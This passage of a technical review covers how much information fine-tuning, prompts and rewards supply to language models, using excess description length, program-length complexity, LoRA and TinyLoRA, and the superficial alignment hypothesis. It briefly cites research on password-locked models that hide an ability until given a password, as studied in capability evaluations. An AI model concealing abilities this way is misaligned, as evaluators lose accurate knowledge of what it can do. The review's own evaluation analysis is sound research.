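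Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the algorithm desirable, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently, and they advise using the same algorithm in every comparison. That is fair only if the algorithm suits all the models equally well. Finzi and colleagues tune the training settings to get the shortest total code, and an evaluator could similarly report the lowest EDL among several training recipes that reach a given test loss. As with intrinsic dimension, the evaluator would learn more from a low figure than from a high one.

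### Can one label supply many bits?

According to the abstract of *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance when the ability is latent. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a toy model they call hypothesis collapse. A learner considers $m$ equally likely rules, then sees an example whose label only one of them predicts. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls from $\log_2 m$ bits to zero. Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can therefore supply $\log_2 m$ bits about the rule while adding at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$ bits to EDL, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels. On this account, a yes-or-no answer could remove 10 bits of uncertainty and add only 1 bit to EDL.

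In this toy model, though, a label's codelength always equals the reduction in the learner's uncertainty. If $c$ of the $m$ rules predict the label, the learner gives it probability $c/m$ before seeing it, so its codelength is $\log_2(m/c)$. Afterwards $c$ rules remain, so the uncertainty has fallen from $\log_2 m$ to $\log_2 c$, which is also a reduction of $\log_2(m/c)$.

Suppose that only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes" for some question. A "yes" would settle 10 bits, but it would also take 10 bits to encode, because the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024. A "no" is far more likely and settles almost nothing, so the question settles only about 0.01 bits on average. The limit of $\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$ holds for the average label, for both the uncertainty and the codelength, and a surprising label can exceed it. (The formal proposition also assumes that every label has the same number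 of rules predicting it. If one label has only one such rule, there must be as many labels as rules, and $\log_2 m$ and $\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$ are the same number.)

A single example can still have a large effect. Its label may be a whole worked solution, and 300 tokens at one bit each could in principle identify one rule out of $2^{300}$. One example may also be enough because the model has few candidates to choose from. Donoway and colleagues point out that correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of response the evaluator wants, which takes 1.6 bits if all three are equally likely. The model then saves 1.6 bits on every later question of this sort, or 1,600 bits over 1,000 questions. The model could already add, and it learns from the example only that the evaluator wants it to.

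### Labels without a pattern

If someone assigns yes-or-no labels by flipping a coin, nothing in the training set helps with new questions. Encoding 1,000 such labels during the first pass of training takes about 1,000 bits. A sensible final model would also need about 1,000 bits for 1,000 fresh labels, so EDL, which is the difference, is about zero. EDL fell to near zero when Donoway and colleagues randomly permuted the labels in the experiments they preview. The prequential regret that Yang and colleagues study instead subtracts the final model's codelength for the training labels themselves. A model that had memorised all 1,000 would need almost no bits for them, so the regret would be close to 1,000 bits.

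Donoway and colleagues say that EDL stays near zero on random labels however long training lasts. This can't be right for a model that becomes overconfident. Suppose that after memorising the labels, the model is 99% sure of its answer to every new question but is right only half the time. Its test loss is then 3.3 bits per question, and EDL is about −2,300 bits. Elsewhere, they interpret a large negative EDL as a sign that the model has absorbed information specific to the training set.

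Hewitt and Liang's control task also uses random labels, but each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so the labels follow a pattern that can be learned and that generalises. EDL would correctly be well above zero, because nobody could have elicited those tags from the frozen model. An evaluator could use an arbitrary but consistent task like this to measure the EDL that teaching produces on a particular model.

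### Why EDL per example can rise and then fall

Donoway and colleagues predict that as the training set grows, EDL per example will fall steadily in elicitation, while in teaching it will first rise. Their explanation for the rise is that a new ability often has many parts, which they model with the coupon collector's problem. A task consists of $K$ concepts, and each training example shows one of them at random. Once the model has seen a concept, its loss on examples of that concept drops by $\Delta$ bits. After $n$ examples,

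$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] \approx \Delta\Bigl[K\bigl(1 - e^{-n/K}\bigr) - n\,e^{-n/K}\Bigr].$$

The first term counts $\Delta$ bits for each concept that has appeared in training, and the second subtracts what the unseen concepts would add to the codelength of $n$ new examples. With little data, almost every training example shows a new concept, but so would almost every test example, so EDL is only about $\Delta n^2/2K$. Once every concept has appeared, EDL levels off at $K\Delta$. EDL per example peaks in between, at about $1.79K$ examples.

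The peak comes before full coverage. With 300 concepts, it comes at about 540 examples, when the model has seen 83% of the concepts. Seeing all of them takes nearly 1,900 examples on average. According to the paper's proposition, EDL accelerates as $n$ approaches $K \ln K$, the approximate number of examples needed for full coverage, but by the formula, total EDL accelerates only until $n = K$.

The formula also describes the invented learners, with $t$ in place of $K$ and $\Delta = 0.9$. Their EDL per example, in bits, is:

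| Training examples | Fast learner ($t = 10$) | Slow learner ($t = 300$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.23 |
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

An evaluator who tests 30, 100 and 300 examples finds that EDL per example falls for the fast learner and rises for the slow learner, as predicted. An evaluator who started at 1,000 examples would see both curves fall. The fast learner's curve also rises at first, up to about 17 examples. With learning curves of this shape, EDL per example falls from the start only if the first example removes more than half of the avoidable loss. The direction of the curve therefore depends on the dataset sizes tested, and the position of the peak is more informative.

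The experimental results fit the prediction. Donoway and colleagues report that, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell with dataset size in elicitation and initially rose in teaching. The pattern held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* also lists reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following among the task types tested. Agreement across model families makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one model. For an ordinary model, however, someone has to decide beforehand which tasks count as elicitation, so the pattern can be no more convincing than those decisions.

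### Format can hide the signature

Many models lose points at first because they write their answers in the wrong form. Learning the right form lowers the test loss, so EDL includes it. EDL excludes wording that the final model still can't predict, which is an advantage over counting all the bits in the demonstrations. But if every solution in the dataset has the same house style, bits learned about the style count as much as bits learned about the chemistry.

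Donoway and colleagues model a task that has both a format and a capability to learn. Suppose the format adds 5 bits to the loss at first, which training removes at a steady rate over 20 examples. The capability is new to the model and removes 1 bit over 400 examples, also at a steady rate. The contributions to EDL per example are:

| Training examples | From format | From capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
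| 20 | 2.50 | 0.03 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 800 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The total falls over the first 200 examples, which looks like elicitation even though the model is learning something new. The rise between 200 and 400 examples is small and would be easy to miss. Elicitation can also be mistaken for teaching. If the capability were latent and contributed only 5 bits, the 50 bits from the format would raise the EDL from 5 bits to 55.

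Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand, for example with clear instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt. Scoring only the answer tokens removes the bits in a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", but a model may still have to learn whether to write "B" or the text of option B. Permuting the labels would help, because it keeps the format but removes the connection between question and answer. Any EDL that remains is an estimate of the format's contribution.

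EDL does not count the information in the inputs, so worked examples in the prompt can make teaching look like elicitation. If the examples demonstrate a method that the model did not know, they supply the ability as well as the format, and the labels that follow will take very few bits to encode.

### Rare questions

EDL averages over the whole test distribution, so an ability that matters for only a few questions contributes very little. Donoway and colleagues show that if training lowers the loss by $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of questions, the average improvement is $\pi\Delta$. If 1% of the questions in a chemistry test concern a dangerous synthesis, and training lowers the loss on those by 2 bits, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits, which most evaluators would not notice.

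An evaluator interested in the synthesis needs to train and test the model on questions about it. Combining specialised training data with a general test set gives meaningless results. Suppose the fast learner trained on 1,000 synthesis questions, and its loss on the general test fell only from 1 bit to 0.991. The first pass would still take 109 bits, but the subtracted term would be 991 bits, so EDL would be −882 bits even though the training had worked perfectly.

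### Teaching the skill beforehand

The strongest evidence that EDL responds to latent ability comes from experiments in which Donoway and colleagues trained a model on a related skill before a task it had to be taught. In their example, they taught multiplication through operator notation. This prior training reduced the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from initially rising to falling.

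In most elicitation research, nobody knows for certain what the frozen model could already do. In this experiment, the researchers taught the model the skill themselves, as Greenblatt and colleagues did when they trained models to hide an ability behind a password. The experiment also comes close to providing a baseline that would help interpret intrinsic dimension, namely a second model with the same general pretraining but without the ability. The model still needed the information that the skill requires, but it had received most of it before the measurement began.

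Training on multiplication may also make a model better at handling digits or giving short numerical answers, which would lower EDL even if no knowledge of multiplication transferred. Teaching addition in the same notation would be a useful control. Arithmetic is also an unusually clear-cut case. A model presumably knows some parts of a complicated laboratory procedure and not others, so its EDL would lie between the extremes and measure how much the model was missing.

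A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability, either. Choosing one of the 25 possible letter-shifting ciphers takes only 4.6 bits, so a model that had never seen a cipher might learn one with an EDL of a few bits. *Bits That Count* states in its abstract that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, but this can only be true of abilities that take many bits to teach.

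### Bits per trainable parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives the amount of generalisable information absorbed per parameter. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when this figure passes a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. According to *Bits That Count*, such limits describe a trade-off between data and parameter count, and predict when LoRA will underperform.

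Suppose an elicited ability has an EDL of 500 bits and a taught one 500,000. At these thresholds, the elicited ability needs a smaller adapter, with 5,000 to 50,000 parameters (10 to 100 per bit), while the taught one needs up to 500,000 (at most 1 per bit).

The teaching threshold could well be the point where the adapter is full, since the LoRA adapters that Tan and colleagues tested on their main model held 2.0 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter. The threshold for EDL should be somewhat lower, because an adapter also stores details of the training set that do not generalise. But an adapter with 0.05 bits per parameter is far from full, so something else must limit performance in elicitation. Perhaps a very small set of weights cannot change the model's computation in all the necessary places, even if the change takes few bits to describe. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical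 basis for both thresholds is an open question.

The elicitation figures are at least consistent with *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which recovered 95% of the performance gap by training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits each, 10,000 parameters correspond to an EDL of 100 to 1,000 bits. In the paper's simplified picture, each trained parameter helps encode how to access knowledge the model already has. The paper also reports that the relationship between parameters and performance holds for reasoning models and when models use more computation to answer.

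An evaluator could turn the thresholds into a test by shrinking an adapter until it performs worse than full fine-tuning, then measuring how many bits per parameter it has absorbed. Results are comparable only between adapters of the same kind, because Tan and colleagues found that capacity per parameter varies widely between kinds. A soft prompt, for example, might perform worse than full fine-tuning on a task the model has to be taught at well under 1 bit per parameter, close to the range that Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation.

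## The shortest program that makes a model succeed

Excess description length applies only to interventions that train a model on labels, so it cannot compare an adapter with a written prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring both by the length of a complete computer program that loads the frozen model, applies the intervention and answers the questions. They wanted to settle a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that language models acquire nearly all their abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly changes how they present those abilities.

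### A dispute about style

The hypothesis comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. People then compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their view that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for later training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

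Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their chat versions one token at a time. At each point in the chat model's answers, they checked which token the pretrained model would have written next. On average, the chat model's token was the pretrained model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". These percentages probably understate the effect of the later training, because the pretrained model was always continuing the chat model's own text, and a single changed token, such as a digit in a sum, can decide the rest of an answer. Lin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three worked examples, that made some pretrained models perform as well as their fine-tuned versions.

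Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a few examples were not enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples, and accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. On grade-school maths, most of the drop in formatting errors came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of the problems after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, compared with 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. GPT-4o, as judge, nevertheless preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time. The main evidence for the hypothesis was preference ratings, which can evidently reward style over correctness.

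Raghavendra and colleagues also taught Llama-3 8B about 100 news events that took place after its pretraining data ended. Its score on questions that combined one of these events with another fact rose from 12% to 37%, so later training can add knowledge.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that post-training (all training after pretraining) mostly extracts behaviour already in the model. It still calls the hypothesis wrong, because learning to write out a long chain of reasoning improves scores on many hard tests, which is far from superficial. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends a strong version of the hypothesis, in which no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. That version is true by definition and leaves open how much post-training can teach.

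### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "knowledge" and "superficial" with program lengths. A task $T$ consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, and a program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

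The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum when the program can also read a model's weights $\theta$ without paying for them. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

In the invented French vocabulary test, a near-perfect score has a complexity of about 50,000 bits, the length of the answer key. Its conditional complexity for a model that knows French is at most the combined length of a 320-bit prompt and a short script. Complexity also depends on the target score, since a program that has to get only half of the words right needs at most 25,000 bits.

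A very short program can perform the letter-shifting cipher without a model, so no model can contain much information about the cipher. Intrinsic dimension and excess description length do not by themselves distinguish an easy task like this from an ability the model already has.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that some program of at most $b$ bits brings the model to the score $\delta$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model is adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. This claim is weaker than the original. It concerns many tasks rather than all of them, so tasks involving recent news events do not refute it.

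The information a model contains about a task cannot be negative, since a program can ignore the weights. It also cannot exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights by more than a small constant, because a program could include that description. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the limit is about 112 billion bits.

No general method can calculate these quantities, even in the special case of a task with no input and only one correct output. In that case, the quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If a general method could calculate it, a short program could use that method to search for a string whose shortest program is at least a million bits long, and then print that string. But the short program would be far less than a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

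The length of any program that reaches the target is still an upper bound on the conditional complexity. There is no such shortcut for $I(T_\delta;\theta)$, because one would also have to prove that no short program can do the task without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure it, and instead choose tasks that plausibly have high complexity.

The definitions also ignore running time. A short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, although no computer could finish the search. Perfect chess therefore has low complexity, and a model that played it instantly would contain little information about it by these definitions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the definitions to judge whether a model's weights are safe to release, on the grounds that weights containing little information about a dangerous task don't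 make it easier. But such weights could still make the task easier if the short program that works without the model would take a million years to run.

### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

In the experiments, a program's length is the size of its Python script plus the size of any data or weight files the script loads. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build these programs in three ways.

A prompt program contains a prompt compressed by arithmetic coding, so the prompt takes as many bits as its codelength under the frozen model. The program decodes the prompt and places it before every test question. Some prompts contain only worked examples, while others follow URIAL and combine a written explanation of the task with two examples.

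A data program contains compressed training examples. It decodes them batch by batch with a prequential code and fine-tunes the model as it goes. This code must also cover the questions, because the program has no other source for them. The programs used between 8 and 32,768 examples, or the full training set.

An adapter program contains trained LoRA weights, at 16 bits per parameter. Its length is the same whether the adapter was trained on ten examples or 100,000. A variant called Bayesian LoRA learns how many parameters to keep and how precisely to store them.

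The result is always a file with a length and a score, so all three appear on the same graph. An invented example shows why their lengths tend to differ. If a worked maths problem takes 300 bits, a prompt containing two takes 600 bits. A training set of 1,000 takes at most 300,000 bits, and fewer as the model gets better at predicting the problems. A rank-1 adapter on 64 matrices of side 4,096 has 524,288 parameters, which take 8.4 million bits. The adapter is shorter than its training data only if it was trained on more than about 28,000 such problems.

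### A few hundred bytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three frozen models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two sizes of Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion, taken from the end of their first stage of training. The tasks were solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), translating from English to French (FLORES-200), and following instructions that software can check, such as "do not use commas" (IFEval).

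With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), Olmo3-32B solved 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Most of these bits probably encode the Python script. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that the script for prompt programs takes 3,704 bits, and the shortest programs on their curves are mostly prompt programs. If these two are also prompt programs, their compressed prompts take only 654 and 288 bits, the size of 82 and 36 characters of plain text. Even a program that runs the frozen model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits.

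Grade-school arithmetic and the ability to read word problems can't fit into 654 bits, so Olmo3-32B must already have had most of that ability. Its low score without a prompt may largely reflect how the question was presented. The two worked examples in a URIAL-style prompt solve different problems from those in the test, so they presumably help mostly through what Chlon and Huang call prior repair.

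Further gains take far more bits. Raising Olmo3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes). Even the largest programs did not do substantially better.

Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training data among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest, with some variation between models and tasks. Where adapters fall in this order depends on which ones Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried. Their smallest adapter started with rank 1 in every layer it modified, whereas the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning take up 208 bits, not counting the script. Counting 16 bits per parameter may also greatly overstate an adapter's length. David and colleagues stored an adapter at about one bit per value, and it kept 86% of its gain on GSM8K.

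Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining methods. The combined program trained on a small set of examples, recorded how each batch changed the weights, and applied those changes in proportions stored as parameters. This did not improve on the existing curves. They say it is unclear whether the curves are already close to the true minimum or this idea was poor.

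### Before and after post-training

The same methods can start from other checkpoints of a model. Their best GSM8K score with Olmo3-7B was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. Unlike the intrinsic-dimension results, this comparison uses one architecture and one set of methods, and it leaves little doubt that pretraining supplied most of what the task requires. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% from random weights and 68.5% from pretrained weights. Even nonsense can satisfy some IFEval instructions, such as an instruction not to use commas.

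With Olmo3-7B's pretrained weights, reaching the best score took a program of about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly affected performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training brings abilities to the surface in the sense of making them accessible to much shorter programs.

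Post-training would also shorten the programs if it taught the model new abilities, because a later program doesn't have to contain what is already in the weights. For both model families, the post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. As a check, they ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

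The models apparently also had more pretraining between the two checkpoints. The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, and Olmo3-7B on another 150 billion. Post-training used about 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for Olmo3. Some of the reduction in program length may therefore be due to what is essentially more pretraining.

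The hypothesis is harder to support at the highest scores. The best result Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from SmolLM3's pretrained weights was 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 82.8% from its post-trained weights. The only known way to reach 82.8% is to supply the rest of the training or the resulting weights. A short program that closes the gap may exist, but these experiments provide no evidence that the last 24 points were latent in the pretrained model.

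### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues showed that accuracy keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should not require a few examples to teach a model everything it can learn, so their definition includes a target score. A model can be adaptable to GSM8K at 70% with very few bits, while reaching 95% might take an enormous number. Both sides can then accept the same curve and disagree only about how high a score "superficial" should cover.

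Another critique defines superficial knowledge by its location in the model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained Llama-2 to imitate its chat version by changing only the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. This eliminated toxic and unsafe answers in their tests, but on average it recovered only 58% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K and 78% of its gain on a test of truthfulness. They conclude that alignment is not merely superficial.

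Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K gave neither a short program nor a high score, and they see no reason why superficial knowledge must be available to a single linear layer. A method that changes only the last step of the computation can also supply a very long message, because the output layer is large. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, which take 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each.

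Conversely, a change can begin early in the network and leave most of what the model represents intact. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training affects a model's judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models with published intermediate checkpoints, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, but the model's representation of the text was largely preserved. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as that representation is concerned, but not with the idea that post-training affects only the final stages of processing. The location of a change does not determine how many bits are needed to describe it.

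Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to work that compresses the weight changes from fine-tuning to one bit each. For a model with 3 billion parameters, those changes take 3 billion bits, while their compressed maths dataset takes about 30 million bits. A program that contains the dataset and repeats the training would therefore be about 100 times shorter than one that contains the weight changes.

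The same reasoning undermines one of the paper's own figures. The paper reports that SmolLM3's performance on GSM8K levels off only at 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), and its abstract says that strong performance can require programs of gigabytes. But 50 billion bits is the size of all 3 billion weights, at 16 bits each, after fine-tuning on the full maths dataset. A program that contained the 30 million bits of data and repeated that training exactly would produce the same weights and score, and would be about 1,700 times shorter. The true complexity at that score is therefore at most a few megabytes.

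### What the program length leaves out

Python and all its libraries don't count toward the program's length, which is reasonable if sender and receiver both have them, just as they both have the frozen model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that one could abuse this rule by hiding a program's contents in a library, and say they did not. The most specialised library they use performs arithmetic coding with a language model.

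In theory, the choice of programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That guarantee is less useful for programs of 4,000 bits than for programs of a million. If the free machinery included a command to load a model and apply a prompt, the 4,358-bit program might shrink to fewer than 1,000 bits. The absolute lengths at the short end of the curve therefore mean little, and comparing each program with the 2,952 bits needed to run the frozen model with an empty prompt is more informative. By that measure, the intervention that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% added about 1,400 bits.

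The work of finding a good program also doesn't count toward its length. To make training data for IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a stronger model, Olmo3 32B Thinking, write ten answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. Leaving this work out is right for measuring information, because anything the stronger model contributed has to reach the frozen model through the bits in the file. Keeping the best-scoring program at each length favours lucky runs if the scores come from the test set, but GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so luck might add a point or two rather than forty.

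A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are an extreme case. A password of 20 random letters takes 94 bits to write down, so the locked ability has very low conditional complexity. But guessing the password would take more attempts than any computer could make. For someone without the password, fine-tuning on a few demonstrations is a much longer program but far easier to obtain. An evaluator who wants to know whether an ability is in the weights should look for the shortest program. To learn what a malicious user could do, the evaluator also needs to know how hard that program is to find.

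Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against program length because they see no principled way to choose a single length and score at which adaptation counts as superficial. Olmo3-32B can reach 70% on GSM8K with a program of at most 5,000 bits, but the programs they report that reach 78% are all longer than a million bits.

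## What a reward supplies compared with a demonstration

Most of the measurements so far concern models trained on demonstrations. But Morris and colleagues trained the 26-byte adapter with rewards, and adapters of the same size did much worse when trained on demonstrations. The usual explanation is that a reward supplies far less information than a demonstration, so the adapter has less to store.

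### At most one bit per answer

Text used to train language models usually has a codelength of about one bit per token, so a demonstration of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 bits. In RL, the model writes the 1,000 tokens itself, and the grader's right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit. John Schulman made this argument in Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article on LoRA.

The formal version of the argument looks at how one answer changes the weights. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the family to which GRPO belongs, the model writes an answer $\tau$ and the update is

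$$G = A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely. The advantage $A$ is a number computed from the reward, such as the difference between the answer's score and its group's average. The grader has no influence on which answer the model writes, so the direction alone reveals nothing about how the grader marks. Whatever the update reveals about the reward function $R$ must come through $A$:

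$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

If $A$ can take $B$ different values, this is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however many weights the model has.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B generated 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has about 3 million parameters for this model, worked as well as full fine-tuning. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as expected if they were running out of capacity.

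The bound applies only to policy-gradient methods. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model could learn much more from each attempt if the algorithm also trained it to predict its surroundings. The bound is also only an upper limit, and a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

One bit per token is also an upper limit. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses a method in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides a training signal at every token. Two tokens may change the weights in nearly the same way, so the number of tokens can greatly overstate how much the model can reuse. The thousandfold difference between demonstrations and rewards is therefore a ratio of two upper limits.

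Morris and colleagues also argue that nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features matter, so a model trained on it has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. Under RL, they say, features that lead to right answers recur among the rewarded answers, while irrelevant variation averages out over many samples. They therefore hypothesise that a small adapter uses up its capacity on irrelevant detail when it learns from demonstrations, but not from rewards.

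### TinyLoRA

Testing this requires adapters much smaller than LoRA allows. The starting point is an earlier method called LoRA-XS, which uses the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix $W$. This decomposition splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest pairs and trains only a small core matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

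The columns of $V$ are the input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. All three stay frozen, so the adapter can only recombine the directions that already have the largest strengths in the matrix. The core has $r^2$ entries, so the smallest LoRA-XS adapter, with $r = 1$, has one parameter per matrix. For a Llama model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each, that is 560 parameters.

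TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced, replaces the core with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i.$$

Training changes only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$, which several weight matrices can share. If all the matrices share a single coefficient, the whole adapter has one parameter. Morris and colleagues used $r = 2$ in their main experiments.

A receiver with the frozen model can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from its weights and regenerate the random matrices from a seed, so the sender only has to transmit the coefficients. However, reversing the signs of both directions in a pair leaves the decomposition equally valid but makes the same coefficients produce a different adapter. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), who tested TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*, found that different GPU models often produced different signs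 for 7% to 15% of the pairs. Specifying the signs for the 196 matrices that TinyLoRA modifies in Qwen2.5-7B would take up to 196 bits, almost as many as 13 coefficients at 16 bits each. Agreeing on a sign convention beforehand would make these extra bits unnecessary.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K and reported these scores on the test problems:

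| Trained parameters | Trained by RL (GRPO) | Trained on demonstrations (SFT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. With RL, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

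The size of the gain depends on a starting score that the paper reports inconsistently. The text gives 76% for the untrained model, but the main results table gives 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. The trained models in that table learned from a different set of harder problems, but that can't affect an untrained model's score. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters with RL added about 3 points instead of 15, and training 13 with SFT lowered the score. The 76% could also be a real measurement under stricter grading, in which case much of the gain may have come from learning to present answers correctly.

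The same table shows larger gains on harder tests. With 13 parameters, the score rose from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC 2023, two American mathematics competitions. Morris and colleagues took their starting scores from an earlier paper, however, and these scores mostly look like those of a different model. Qwen2.5-7B comes in a base version and an Instruct version, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions and solve maths problems. Kulkarni and colleagues measured both without any adapter, always taking the model's most likely token:

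| Test | Starting score (Morris) | With 13 parameters (Morris) | Untrained base model (Kulkarni) | Untrained Instruct model (Kulkarni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 75.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 41.2 |

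On every test but Minerva Math, the starting scores are close to the base model's, and the scores with 13 parameters are close to those of the untrained Instruct model. The table may therefore mostly show the difference between two versions of Qwen. AIME and AMC are also small, with 30 and 40 problems, so a few lucky answers change the score by several points.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that training up to 16 parameters with GRPO raised the Instruct model's GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points. This was not an exact replication, since they trained on harder problems and shared the coefficients differently. But they also found that a LoRA adapter with tens of millions of parameters added only about 3 points on MATH-500, so this model apparently had little left to elicit.

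### What the small adapters change

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did improve a lot in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, but the improvement depended on how they generated the answers. One method draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The other, called greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. These are the scores after GRPO training:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, greedy |
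|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
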